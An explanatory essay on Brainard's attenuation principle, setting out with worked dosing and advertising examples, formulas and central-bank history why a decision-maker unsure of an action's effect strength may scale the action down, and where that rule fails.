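# Should an AI agent act less when it is unsure how strongly its actions work? Brainard's attenuation principle and its limits

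## Acting when the strength of an action's effect is unknown

According to Brainard's attenuation principle, a result in the theory of economic policy, a policymaker who does not know how strongly a policy works should usually do less than the best estimate suggests. The American economist William Brainard showed this in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967). Central banks made the principle well known, but the basic argument is not specific to interest rates. It applies to any person or machine that has to choose how much of something to do.

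Suppose a doctor wants to lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points. The doctor knows that the drug lowers blood pressure, but is far less sure how much each milligram will lower it in this patient, because people respond differently. A dose that suits the average patient will leave a resistant one with high blood pressure and may make a sensitive one faint.

Another example is a software agent that sets the advertising budget for a shop with stock to clear by the end of the month. More advertising sells more goods, but the agent does not know how many more per hundred dollars. Spending too little leaves goods unsold, while spending too much brings in orders the shop cannot fill.

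### The gap and the cost of missing

Both cases involve a gap, an action and an effect strength. The *gap* is the distance between where the outcome would be without any action and where the decision-maker wants it to be. The *action* is the amount the decision-maker chooses, in units such as milligrams or dollars. The *effect strength* is how much the outcome moves per unit of action (economists call it the multiplier). With a gap g, an action a and an effect strength b, the action moves the outcome by ba, and the decision-maker misses the target by g − ba. This assumes that doubling the dose doubles its effect, which is often a fair approximation for modest doses but false for large enough doses of nearly anything.

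The obvious way to choose an action is to divide the gap by the best estimate of the effect strength. This gives the *plug-in action*, which would be best if the estimate were exactly right. Treating estimated effects as noiseless in this way is ubiquitous in applied economic work, according to *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026).

Whether the plug-in action is a good choice depends on the penalty for missing the target. Most of the literature uses *squared loss*, in which the penalty is the square of the miss. Landing 4 above the target therefore carries the same penalty as landing 4 below it. Doubling a miss quadruples the penalty, so a miss of 2 has a penalty of 4 and a miss of 4 has a penalty of 16.

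The first of these properties may not hold. A doctor who fears an overdose more than another week of high blood pressure does not have squared loss, and may do best to choose a different dose. The second is easier to defend. Martin (1999), in *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, points out that many other loss functions also penalise large misses more than proportionally when they are approximated by a quadratic curve near the target.

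Squared loss also penalizes the variance of the outcome, which measures how widely the outcome scatters around its own average, and the rest of the argument depends on this. The average squared miss equals the square of the average miss plus this variance. In *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999), Batini, Martin and Salmon of the Bank of England call a policymaker's concern with both parts vital to understanding Brainard's insight.

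For example, suppose one option always leaves the outcome 3 short of the target, for a squared loss of 9. A second option is right on average, but it lands 4 too high half the time and 4 too low the other half, for a squared loss of 16. The first option is better by this measure, even though it always falls short. So a decision-maker may have reason to accept a shortfall on average in exchange for a more predictable result. This exchange is possible only if the size of the action affects how much the outcome varies.

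### Additive and multiplicative uncertainty

Often it has none. The patient may eat a salty dinner or sleep badly before the next reading, and a holiday weekend may lift the shop's sales. Events like these push the outcome around by the same amount whatever the dose or the budget. This is *additive uncertainty*. Call the disturbance u, let it average zero, and suppose for the moment that the effect strength b is known. Then one line of algebra settles the matter:

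average of (g − ba − u)² = (g − ba)² + variance of u

Multiplying out the square also produces a term proportional to u, which averages to zero because u does. On the right-hand side, the action appears only in the first part, which is zero when a = g/b, the plug-in action. The second part is a loss that doesn't depend on the action, so the best action is the same however large the disturbances are.

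Montiel Olea and colleagues use the same equation for several targets at once, and they assume that the disturbance is independent of the data from which the decision-maker estimates the effects. If the two are linked, their results may not hold.

Economists call this property *certainty equivalence* because the best action under uncertainty is the same as it would be if every uncertain quantity were known to equal its average. Herbert Simon published a version of the theorem in 1956, and Henri Theil published another in 1957.

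Simon's version came out of a practical problem. The historian of economics Judy Klein recounts in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies* that the US Air Force and Navy were paying a team at the Carnegie Institute of Technology to work out how a firm should set its monthly production, workforce and inventory when future demand was uncertain. The team needed a rule that a middle manager could set up with a few hours on a desk calculator, and that someone without mathematical training could recalculate in five minutes each month. Simon showed that with quadratic costs the planner needs only the expected demand and can ignore the rest of the probability distribution, which made the calculation much easier.

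Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, studied plans that run over several periods, where the decision-maker chooses a strategy, a rule for responding to information as it arrives. He showed that, under certain conditions, the first action of the best strategy is the same as it would be if every uncertain element were equal to its mean.

QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, a teaching text with code, checks this result numerically by solving a simple control problem at 80 levels of noise, with the standard deviation of the disturbance running from 0 to 3. The best response to a given state is the same at every level. Only the expected loss changes, and the part due to noise is proportional to the square of the standard deviation.

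Uncertainty about the starting point can fall under the same heading. A doctor's blood pressure cuff may give a slightly wrong reading, and a central bank sees only a first estimate of national output. Batini and colleagues report a 1977 result by the economist Gregory Chow that measurement error should not affect the choice of action if it can be treated as one more additive disturbance. They add that this can fail when different kinds of disturbance call for different responses and poor measurement makes it hard to tell which has occurred. A decision-maker who distrusts the reading may also conclude that the gap is probably smaller than it looks, and so act less. This changes the estimate of the gap but not the rule for choosing an action based on that estimate.

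The analysis so far assumed that the effect strength is known. When it is uncertain, an action of size a moves the outcome by a times an uncertain number, so the action itself makes the outcome less predictable. If the effect strength has a standard deviation of σ, the action contributes a²σ² to the outcome's variance. Doubling the action quadruples this contribution, which is zero if the agent does not act. Uncertainty that grows with the size of the action in this way is called *multiplicative uncertainty*.

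Starting from no action, a larger action now brings the average outcome closer to the target but also spreads the possible outcomes more widely, so it reduces one part of squared loss and increases the other. Under additive uncertainty, the decision-maker could remove the average miss without adding variance. The trade-off here leads to Brainard's result. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2019) states that a policymaker who is unsure of the economic outlook should act as though the best expectation were certain to come true, while one who is unsure of the effects of policy should act less than under certainty.

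The strength of an action's effect can be uncertain for two reasons. It may vary from one occasion to the next, as the response to a drug varies between patients, or it may be a fixed number that the decision-maker doesn't know. Dupraz and colleagues note that Brainard's solution applies in both cases, and for a single action the arithmetic is the same. The difference matters when the action is repeated, because the decision-maker can learn a fixed number over time.

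Both readings also assume that the decision-maker can quantify the uncertainty. Batini and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since policymakers may be unsure about the basic form of the right model as well as the numbers in it.

### Why AI agents meet this problem

An *AI agent* here means an AI system that takes actions through tools or controls and observes their results. Most current agents are built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text.

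Definitions of an AI agent vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements for the 30 products it catalogues instead of choosing among existing definitions. An agent must work with little human oversight, pursue high-level objectives such as "make money" by breaking them into smaller ones, change its surroundings directly through tools, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* similarly describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy and adapt to changing inputs.

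These requirements nearly guarantee that an agent will meet unknown effect strengths. An instruction such as "make money" supplies a goal, and the tools supply levers, but neither says how far the result moves when the agent pulls a lever by a given amount. A manager who has run the same shop for ten years has a decent feel for what a hundred dollars of advertising does. A general-purpose agent that started work there this morning has, at best, an average from other shops. (Plenty of an agent's actions have no size at all, such as deleting a file or sending a particular email, and for those the question does not arise in this form.)

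Even large experiments can leave the strength of an effect uncertain. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large field experiments with American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An interval that wide, centred on a return of 50 per cent, includes both breaking even and doubling the money.

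The intervals are wide because individual customers' purchases vary so much, with a standard deviation commonly ten times the mean, that the small effect of an advert is hard to detect. This noise in sales is additive, so it would not change the best action for an agent that already knew the effect strength. But an agent that has to estimate the effect strength from sales data will be less certain of it because of the noise. Additive uncertainty can therefore shrink the best action indirectly, by making the estimate less precise.

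Agents already face such choices in *Business Arena* (2026), a benchmark that places language-model agents in a simulated marketplace. They allocate advertising money and see what each campaign contributes. The return can vary a good deal within one run. In one episode, a scaled-back test campaign had a return on investment of 8.93, while all of the episode's advertising together had a return of 4.79. An agent that treated either number as the fixed strength of its advertising would have misjudged the return on the other spending by almost a factor of two.

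### Smaller actions and smaller steps

People who discuss caution often confuse two kinds of restraint. Suppose the plug-in budget for the shop is $6,000. With *gradualism*, the agent spends the full amount more slowly, such as $2,000 a week for three weeks. With *attenuation*, it chooses a smaller action than the plug-in action because the effect strength is uncertain, such as spending $4,000 at once and then stopping. It could also do both by spending $1,000 a week for four weeks.

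In *Gradualism*, a speech he gave as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke (2004) explained Brainard's idea using miniature golf. A player is leading on the final hole but has to use an unfamiliar putter, and does not know how far a stroke of given force will send the ball. The player should hit the ball more softly than usual, accept that it may stop short, and approach the hole in several short putts. The softer first stroke illustrates attenuation, but the ball still has to travel the whole way to the hole, so the series of putts illustrates gradualism.

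Mario Draghi also conflated acting less with acting gradually when, as president of the European Central Bank, he defended a cautious decision in 2019 by saying that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". A policymaker who takes small steps can still make a large change in total.

Martin distinguishes *conservatism*, a smaller response at one moment, from *gradualism*, a response spread over a longer period, and *caution*, a smaller response in total. Conservatism and caution are the same for a one-off action but differ when the decision-maker can act again. In Martin's simplest model of a central bank, a burst of inflation that would otherwise last forever needs the same total response whether or not the bank knows how strongly its actions work, and uncertainty only spreads that response over a longer period. Martin calls this "gradualism without caution". If the inflation fades by itself,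 part of the problem disappears while the bank waits, so uncertainty also makes the total response smaller.

Acting gradually is different from doing less in total, which matters when judging how restrained an agent is. Between January 2001 and June 2003, by Bernanke's count, the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate by 5.5 percentage points in thirteen moves. An observer can infer from the number of moves that the Fed acted gradually, but not whether the total cut was smaller than a fully confident central bank would have chosen. Similarly, an agent that starts with a small purchase may plan to buy less overall or to buy the full amount in stages.

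### A worked case

The simplest version of the problem involves one action, taken once. Suppose the gap is 10 and the effect strength has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Its *relative uncertainty*, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is then one half. In the doctor's case, the patient's blood pressure is 10 points too high, and each milligram lowers it by 2 points on average, though for many patients the figure is closer to 1 or 3. The penalty for missing the target is the square of the distance from it.

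The plug-in action is 5 milligrams. If the patient responds at the average rate, that dose closes the gap exactly. If the true rate is 1 point per milligram, it closes only half the gap, and if the rate is 3, it overshoots by 5 points. The doctor has to decide whether to prescribe less than 5 milligrams, and if so, how much less.

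## Brainard's formula for scaling an action down

The doctor should prescribe 4 milligrams. A dose of a milligrams lowers blood pressure by 2a points on average, so the average miss is 10 − 2a. Because the effect strength has a standard deviation of 1, the dose also adds a² to the variance of the outcome. Under squared loss the two parts add up:

expected loss = (10 − 2a)² + a²

Outside disturbances would add a constant to this, which makes no difference to the choice, so the calculation leaves them out.

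| Dose (mg) | Squared average miss | Variance from the dose | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| 2 | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| 3 | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The first milligram cuts the expected loss by 35, the second by 25, the third by 15 and the fourth by 5. The fifth raises it by 5. Each milligram closes 2 points of the gap on average, but this reduces the squared loss by less as the gap shrinks, and each milligram adds more variance than the one before. The plug-in dose of 5 milligrams has an expected loss of 25, the same as 3 milligrams.

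The same steps work for any numbers. With a gap g and an effect strength that has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected loss of an action a is

(g − μa)² + σ²a²

The loss is lowest where a slightly larger action neither raises nor lowers it. Setting the slope to zero gives −2μ(g − μa) + 2σ²a = 0, and solving for a gives

a = μg / (μ² + σ²)

The plug-in action is g/μ. Dividing the best action by the plug-in action gives the *attenuation factor*:

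attenuation factor = μ² / (μ² + σ²) = 1 / (1 + (σ/μ)²)

The factor depends only on the relative uncertainty σ/μ, not on the size of the gap or the units. For the doctor, σ/μ is one half and its square is one quarter, so the factor is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. This reduces the dose from 5 milligrams to 4 milligrams.

Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, derives this factor for a central bank responding to a fall in demand. Williams writes it in terms of the t-statistic, which is the mean effect divided by its standard deviation, or relative uncertainty turned upside down. A t-statistic of 2 calls for 80 per cent of the response that would be right under certainty, and a t-statistic of 1 calls for half. Researchers commonly treat a t-statistic of about 2 as the threshold for calling an effect statistically significant, so an effect that only just passes that test would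 still justify most of the plug-in action. (Matters get more complicated when the mean and the standard deviation are themselves estimates from data.)

The next table keeps the gap at 10, so that doing nothing always has a loss of 100, and varies the relative uncertainty.

| Relative uncertainty | Attenuation factor | Loss of plug-in action | Loss of attenuated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
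| 0.25 | 0.94 | 6.25 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 25 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 400 | 80 |

Because the formula squares the relative uncertainty, small doubts hardly matter. A decision-maker who is unsure of the effect strength by 10 per cent should scale down by about 1 per cent, and would do almost as well without the adjustment. At a relative uncertainty of 1, the plug-in action is no better than doing nothing, and beyond that it is worse. The attenuated action always beats doing nothing, although by less as uncertainty grows. Williams puts this as "uncertainty does not imply inaction". A very small action, like the doctor's first milligram, adds almost no variance, so some action in the right direction is worth taking as long as the average effect isn't zero.

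Relative uncertainty builds up when an action works through a chain of uncertain steps. For example, interest rates affect output, which affects inflation. In Williams's model, a central bank that cares only about inflation should respond to an inflation shock by multiplying the plug-in action by two attenuation factors, one for each link. If each link has a relative uncertainty of one half, the bank should take 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, of the plug-in action. An advertising agent faces a similar chain if it is unsure how many visitors each dollar brings and, independently, how much each visitor buys.

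### Why the best action falls short on average

The doctor wants to lower blood pressure by 10 points but prescribes four milligrams, knowing that this dose lowers it by only 8 on average. The shortfall can look like a mistake that adding a milligram would fix.

Suppose that half of all patients are resistant and respond at a rate of 1 point per milligram, while the other half are sensitive and respond at a rate of 3. The mean and standard deviation are the same as before. At 5 milligrams, the resistant patient ends up 5 points short of the target and the sensitive patient 5 points past it, so the loss is 25 for each. At 4 milligrams, the resistant patient is 6 points short, for a loss of 36, but the sensitive patient is only 2 points past the target, for a loss of 4. The lower dose therefore reduces the average loss from 25 to 20.

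Cutting the dose reduced the drug's effect by 1 point in the patient who was getting too little and by 3 points in the patient who was getting too much. A change in dose has the largest effect in patients who respond strongly to the drug, and they are the ones who overshoot the target. The best dose therefore falls short of the target on average, even though the doctor dislikes high and low readings equally.

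The Banque de France explains that, for a central bank fighting inflation, the same trade-off means accepting inflation slightly above target to avoid tightening so much that inflation falls well below it.

So an outsider can't judge a decision just by checking whether the forecast hits the target. Williams made this argument in 2013, when critics such as Paul Krugman were accusing the Federal Reserve of doing too little. Inflation was below the Fed's 2 per cent target, unemployment was high, and many forecasters expected both to persist. Williams replied that one would expect such forecasts under a good policy if the policymaker is unsure of its effects.

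I think that is right as far as it goes, but it could excuse almost any shortfall if nobody asks about the amount.

In the one-action model, the best action leaves open a share of the gap equal to one minus the attenuation factor, which is 20 per cent in the doctor's case. A policymaker who expects to leave 60 per cent of the gap open would need a relative uncertainty of about 1.2 to justify doing so, and critics can dispute whether anyone is that unsure. In Williams's estimated model, the best response to the slump was weaker than it would have been under certainty, but still strong.

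### When the effect strength moves with outside events

The formula holds when the outside disturbances are unrelated to the effect strength. Otherwise, the best action can be smaller than the formula gives, or larger than the plug-in action.

This example uses the doctor's numbers for the shop that has stock to clear. The shop wants to sell 10 more crates than in an average month, and a unit of advertising sells 2 more crates on average. Half of all months are slow, with sales 6 crates below average, and a unit of advertising then sells 3 more crates because customers have time to look around. The other half are busy, with sales 6 crates above average, and a unit of advertising sells only 1 more. The agent has to set the budget before it knows which kind of month is coming.

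The agent needs to sell 16 extra crates in a slow month and 4 in a busy one. With the plug-in budget of 5 units, it sells 15 and 5, so it misses by 1 crate either way and the expected loss is 1. With a budget of 5.2 units, it sells 15.6 and 5.2. The misses are then 0.4 and 1.2, and the expected loss falls to 0.8. Here the agent should spend more than the plug-in amount, even though it is as unsure of the effect strength as the doctor was.

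The advertising works best when the shop most needs it, so it offsets some of the swings in sales. The quantity that captures this is the *covariance* between the effect strength and the disturbance, which is negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Writing c for the covariance, the variance of the outcome gains a term 2ac, and the best action becomes

a = (μg − c) / (μ² + σ²)

With the running numbers, the best action is (20 − c)/5, where c is the covariance. A covariance of zero gives 4, as before. At −5 the best action is 5, the same as the plug-in action, and below −5 it is larger. The shop's covariance of −6 gives 5.2. A positive covariance lowers the best action. If advertising sells most in months when sales are already high, it makes the swings in sales larger, and a covariance of 5 lowers the best budget to 3 units.

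The best action exceeds the plug-in action only when the outside disturbances vary a lot. The covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the effect strength here has a standard deviation of 1. Even with a perfect negative correlation, the disturbances would need a standard deviation of more than 5, half the size of the gap. With a correlation of −0.5, they would need a standard deviation of more than 10. A covariance of −2 is too small to push the best action above the plug-in action, but it still raises the best action from 4 to 4.4.

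Dupraz and colleagues point out that Brainard's original paper already describes situations in which uncertainty is a reason to act more strongly.

### Several instruments for one target

According to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, policymakers need as many independent instruments as they have targets. A doctor with one target therefore needs only one drug. If the drugs' effects are known, a second drug adds nothing, because 5 milligrams of either drug, or of any mixture of the two, closes the gap.

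The count fails when the effects are uncertain. Suppose that a second drug also has a mean effect of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a patient's responses to the two drugs are independent. Giving 2.5 milligrams of each still closes the gap on average, but the variance is now 2.5² + 2.5², or 12.5, half that of giving 5 milligrams of one drug. The variance is lower because the errors partly cancel when one drug's effect is weaker than average and the other's is stronger.

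The doctor can then scale down as before. With a milligrams of each drug, the expected loss is (10 − 4a)² + 2a². Its minimum is 11.1, at about 2.22 milligrams of each, compared with 20 for one drug. The patient takes 4.44 milligrams in total instead of 4, and blood pressure falls by 8.9 points on average instead of 8. Adding the second drug therefore makes the doctor less cautious overall, even though the dose of each drug is smaller.

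Brainard compared this to choosing a portfolio. An investor who splits money between two equally promising shares can expect the same return with less risk, if the shares don't rise and fall together. The uncertain strength of each instrument's effect corresponds to the uncertain return on a share. Brainard concluded that a policymaker should generally use every available instrument, even to reach a single target.

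That includes instruments that look clearly inferior. If the second drug has the same mean effect but a standard deviation of 2, the best combination is 3.33 milligrams of the first drug and 0.83 of the second. The expected loss is 16.7, which is still lower than with the first drug alone.

The benefit disappears if the instruments share the same source of error. Williams studies a central bank that can cut interest rates or buy bonds, and assumes that both work through the same channel. The bank is unsure how strongly the economy responds to that channel and how much bond purchases move it. Buying bonds therefore carries all the uncertainty of cutting rates plus some of its own. In this model the bank should not buy bonds until it has cut rates to zero. After that it should buy bonds to replace the stimulus that further rate cuts would have provided, scaled down for the additional uncertainty.

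A doctor would face the same situation with a second brand of the same drug whose tablets varied in strength. Williams concludes that policymakers should rely on the least uncertain instrument and use others only after they have fully used that one. This follows because the instruments work through the same channel, and it would be bad advice for two drugs that work independently. A decision-maker with several tools needs to know both how uncertain each one is and whether they tend to fail together.

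### What the formula assumes

The basic formula, with one instrument and no covariance, relies on the following assumptions:

- The loss is the square of the miss.
- The average effect and its standard deviation are both proportional to the size of the action.
- The decision-maker knows the average gap and the mean and variance of the effect strength.
- Outside disturbances are unrelated to the effect strength, and the action does not change how large they are.
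- The decision-maker acts once, with no chance to correct the result or learn from it.
- The action costs nothing in itself and can be of any size.
- Nobody else changes their behaviour because they expect the decision-maker to hold back.
- Taking no action adds no uncertainty.

Several of these are false in ordinary cases. Advertising costs money whether or not it works, which is a reason to spend less on it that is unrelated to Brainard's. If the pharmacy stocks only 5-milligram tablets that cannot be split, the doctor can give the full plug-in dose, with a loss of 25, or no dose, with a loss of 100, and should give the full dose.

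It is also easy to choose the wrong zero point when applying the formula. Suppose that the patient already takes 3 milligrams a day and still has high blood pressure. If the patient's response to the drug is fixed but unknown, the current blood pressure reading already includes the effect of those 3 milligrams. Only the effect of changing the dose is uncertain, so the doctor should scale down the change. If the response varies from day to day, every milligram adds variance, including the first 3, so the doctor should apply the formula to the total dose. The two methods give the same answer for a patient who has never taken the drug.

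### From Fisher to the central banks

Walter Fisher derived the rule before Brainard, and Montiel Olea and colleagues credit both. Fisher's paper appeared in the *International Economic Review* in January 1962, five years before Brainard's. The discussion-paper version, *Estimation in the Linear Decision Model* (Fisher, 1961), takes the viewpoint of the statistician who supplies the numbers. Fisher showed that the estimates that lead to the best decision differ from the usual ones, and that the statistician can't produce them without knowing something about what the decision-maker wants.

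The doctor's best estimate of the drug's average effect is 2 points per milligram, but the best number to divide the 10-point gap by is 2.5, which is the mean plus the ratio of the variance to the mean. This gives a dose of 4 milligrams. If a statistician reported only the accurate figure of 2, a doctor who trusted it completely would prescribe too much.

Alan Blinder, an economist who served as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve in the 1990s, made Brainard's version famous. Jefferson (2024), in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, recalls that Blinder later wrote that the result was "never far from my mind" in that office, and that "a little stodginess at the central bank is entirely appropriate". According to Dupraz and colleagues, Blinder's book on central banking popularized the principle and gave it its current meaning of "doing less". Blinder called it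 the conservatism principle, but Dupraz and colleagues prefer "attenuation", a more neutral term they take from the economist Vincent Reinhart.

Blinder's advice was to work out the right response while ignoring uncertainty, "and then do less". *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, reports that Blinder thought this extremely wise but admitted that the result was not robust. The paper objects that the advice leaves open how much less to do and whether doing less is always right. Brainard's formula gives the amount for a single action, with cuts ranging from 1 to 80 per cent in the table above. The paper also finds that uncertainty can call for stronger responses when policymakers act repeatedly and don't know how long a shock will last.

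Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, gave the principle its best-known restatement at a conference in Jackson Hole. In *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, Powell (2018) said that someone who is unsure of a medicine's potency, which is the strength of its effect, should "start with a somewhat smaller dose". He added that the principle is "not a universal truth", and that doing too little is worse than doing too much when a central bank is trying to prevent a disaster such as a financial crisis, or when people are starting to lose confidence that inflation will return to target.

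Mario Draghi's remark about tiny steps in a dark room fits Brainard's formula less closely. The European Central Bank had just announced new long-term loans to commercial banks and a longer period of unchanged interest rates. In *Press Conference* (Draghi and de Guindos, 2019), a journalist asks why the bank had not waited for the uncertainty to clear. Draghi was defending the decision to act, and he followed the remark with, "You don't run, but you do move." The uncertainties he listed that day were mostly outside events, such as trade protectionism, Brexit and weakness in emerging markets. Under Brainard's assumptions these are additive, so they give no reason to take a smaller step unless they also make the effects of policy less certain.

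Jefferson also sees an implicit use of Brainard's logic in an earlier episode. In the late 1990s, with unemployment below what many analysts considered sustainable, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan kept persuading colleagues to wait one more meeting before raising interest rates. But by Powell's account, Greenspan doubted whether the economy was overheating at all, since higher productivity might have raised the level of output it could sustain. That is uncertainty about the gap, which may be a reason to wait for more information, but Brainard's formula does not correct for it.

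## How much to scale down when effects are estimated from data

Brainard's formula needs the mean and standard deviation of the effect strength. So far the doctor has known both, but in practice someone has to estimate them. Suppose the patient's response is a fixed number that the doctor doesn't know and estimates from a short trial. The *standard error* of that estimate, which measures how much the estimates would vary if the doctor repeated the trial many times, is 1 point per milligram. The true response is 2 points per milligram, but the trial could easily give an estimate of 1 or 3.

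The obvious step is to use the estimate x in place of the mean and its standard error s in place of the standard deviation:

a = xg / (x² + s²)

Montiel Olea and colleagues call this the *cautious rule*. It is the best choice for someone who considers every possible effect strength equally plausible before seeing the trial result. They compare it with the *plug-in rule*, g/x, and the *do-nothing rule*, which changes nothing, regardless of the data. For each rule, they fix the true effect and calculate the expected loss over all the estimates the data might have produced.

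### Why the plug-in action can explode

The table shows what happens to the doctor's patient, whose true response is 2, when the trial gives different estimates. Doing nothing has a loss of 100.

| Estimated response | Plug-in dose (mg) | Loss | Cautious dose (mg) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 900 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 36,100 | 1 | 64 |

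When the estimate is right or too high, the plug-in dose does slightly better. But when noise in the trial makes the drug look weak, the plug-in dose is large and does serious harm.

The cautious dose rises as the estimate falls from 3 to 1. It peaks at g/(2s), which is 5 milligrams here, when the estimate equals its standard error, and shrinks as the estimate falls further. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes the same turning point for interest rates. Once the average effect is less than one standard deviation from zero, the risk that the policy has the opposite of its intended effect outweighs the need for a larger policy change.

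The expected loss of the plug-in rule is infinite. An estimate is about half as likely to fall between 0.05 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 0.2, because the band is half as wide. But the doses in the lower band are twice as large and the losses about four times as large, so it adds about twice as much to the expected loss. Each next band towards zero, again half as wide, adds about twice as much as the one before, and there are infinitely many such bands.

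This holds for any nonzero true effect and any amount of noise, if the estimation errors are normally distributed. It matters less when the estimate is precise. If the true effect is ten standard errors from zero, nobody would ever see an estimate close enough to zero to matter. Real doses and budgets also have upper limits, which keep the loss finite. But a few very bad outcomes can still dominate the plug-in rule's average performance.

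A more practical measure is the chance that acting leaves the decision-maker worse off than doing nothing. This happens if the action pushes the outcome the wrong way or moves it by more than twice the gap. Under the plug-in rule, one of these occurs exactly when the estimate is below half the true effect. If the true effect equals the standard error, the chance is 30.9 per cent. In the doctor's case, the true effect is twice the standard error, and the chance is still about 16 per cent.

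With the cautious rule, the doctor does harm only if the estimate has the wrong sign, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. A doctor adjusting an existing dose would then cut it when it should go up. When signal and noise are equal, the chance of harm is about 16 per cent, roughly half that of the plug-in rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that, with one instrument, the cautious rule never has a higher chance of doing harm than the plug-in rule. This is because if an action improves on doing nothing, so does any fraction of it.

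### One target and several targets

The statistician Mark Berliner proved in 1983 that, with a single target and a single instrument, the cautious rule has a lower expected loss than doing nothing unless the true effect is zero, in which case the two are equal. For the doctor's patient, the expected loss is about 14 under the cautious rule and 100 under doing nothing.

The answer changes when one action has to meet several targets. Suppose the patient's blood pressure and heart rate are both 10 points too high, and the doctor has one drug. The loss is the sum of the two squared misses, so doing nothing has a loss of 200. If each milligram lowers both readings by 2, a dose of 5 milligrams corrects both. But if each milligram lowers blood pressure by 2 and raises heart rate by 2, one milligram leaves misses of 8 and 12, for a loss of 208. Any larger dose is worse, so the best dose is zero.

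On a plot of blood pressure against heart rate, the patient is a point some distance from the target. The drug moves the patient along a straight line. Its two effects set the direction of the line, and the dose sets only how far the patient moves along it. The right dose reaches the target if the line passes through it, but if the line is at right angles to the direction of the target, any movement along it, in either direction, takes the patient farther away.

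The doctor does not know which case applies. If the drug is useless in this way, any rule that responds to noisy estimates will sometimes give a dose, and its expected loss will be above 200. Doing nothing has a loss of exactly 200 in every case, so it is the only *minimax* rule, meaning the rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove this for two or more targets, provided the decision-maker cannot rule out small effects in every direction.

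With one target, a drug is useless only if it has no effect, and giving such a drug does not add to this loss. The cautious rule can therefore match the worst-case loss of inaction with one target, but it cannot do so here.

When there are several targets and several instruments, doing nothing is also best by a second worst-case standard, which is based on *regret*, the loss beyond what someone who knew the true effects would have suffered. Regret penalises missed opportunities, but acting is still too risky by this standard. Very close to the useless cases are others in which enormous actions would hit every target, and no finite amount of data can reliably tell them apart. A decision-maker who took the enormous action would suffer a huge loss if the useless case were the true one.

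The minimax argument for inaction is weak because it depends on one unfavourable arrangement of effects and ignores the evidence in the data about how likely that arrangement is. It also no longer applies if prior knowledge rules that arrangement out. For example, a doctor who was certain that the drug never raises either reading could exclude the right-angled case. Montiel Olea and colleagues think that policymakers can rarely exclude such cases, because doing so takes quite detailed knowledge of the effects, but they still recommend the cautious rule over inaction.

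Their main argument for it is how little it can lose. For one instrument and several targets, the rule adds up the squared estimates and the squared standard errors across targets:

attenuation factor = sum of x² / (sum of x² + sum of s²)

If the estimated effect is 2 on both readings, each with a standard error of 1, the factor is 8/(8 + 2), or 0.8, and the dose is 4 milligrams as before. If the estimates are 2 for blood pressure and −1 for heart rate, the plug-in dose is 2 milligrams and the cautious dose is 1.4. If the true effects are 2 and −2, the drug is useless, and the loss is 232 with the plug-in dose and 216 with the cautious dose.

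In this two-target case, with independent errors of equal size, the expected loss of the cautious rule is at most 8.7 per cent above that of doing nothing. For the doctor, that means an expected loss of at most about 217, compared with 200 for doing nothing. As targets are added, the worst-case excess shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(8n), where n is the number of targets. If the errors may be correlated in any way, the limit is 10.4 per cent for any number of targets above one. Montiel Olea and colleagues found the 10.4 per cent figure by a numerical search from a million starting points, and have fully proved a looser limit of 16.9 per cent.

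By contrast, inaction can have an expected loss any number of times larger than the rule's. As the data become more precise, the rule's expected loss approaches that of someone who knows the true effects, which is zero if the action can reach every target. For most decision-makers, it would make little sense to give up this potential gain to avoid a possible 10 per cent increase in expected loss.

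The guarantee is weaker with several instruments. For two, the proven ceiling on the excess loss is 87 per cent, although the true worst case may be lower. Berliner showed that when a decision-maker uses five or more estimated instruments for a single target, the plug-in rule does better than the cautious rule whatever the true effects are. The plug-in formula divides by the sum of the squared estimates, and noise in each estimate inflates that sum. With enough instruments, the plug-in action is already too small, and scaling it down again makes it worse. Brainard's advice to use every available instrument therefore needs some care when the decision-maker has to estimate their effects.

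### Bias matters more than noise

A shop's advertising agent may be able to choose between a small trial in its own shop, which would give a noisy estimate that is right on average, and data from a thousand other shops, which would give a very precise estimate of a slightly different number. Statisticians usually compare such estimates by *mean squared error*, which is the variance plus the square of the *bias*, the amount by which an estimate is wrong on average. By this measure, a small bias is acceptable if the estimate is much less noisy.

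Montiel Olea and colleagues argue that a decision-maker who wants protection against bad cases should put more weight on bias. The cautious rule scales down according to the standard error, which measures noise but not bias, so the rule makes no allowance for bias. Doubling the noise does not raise the worst-case expected loss, since only the ratio of the true effect to the noise matters.

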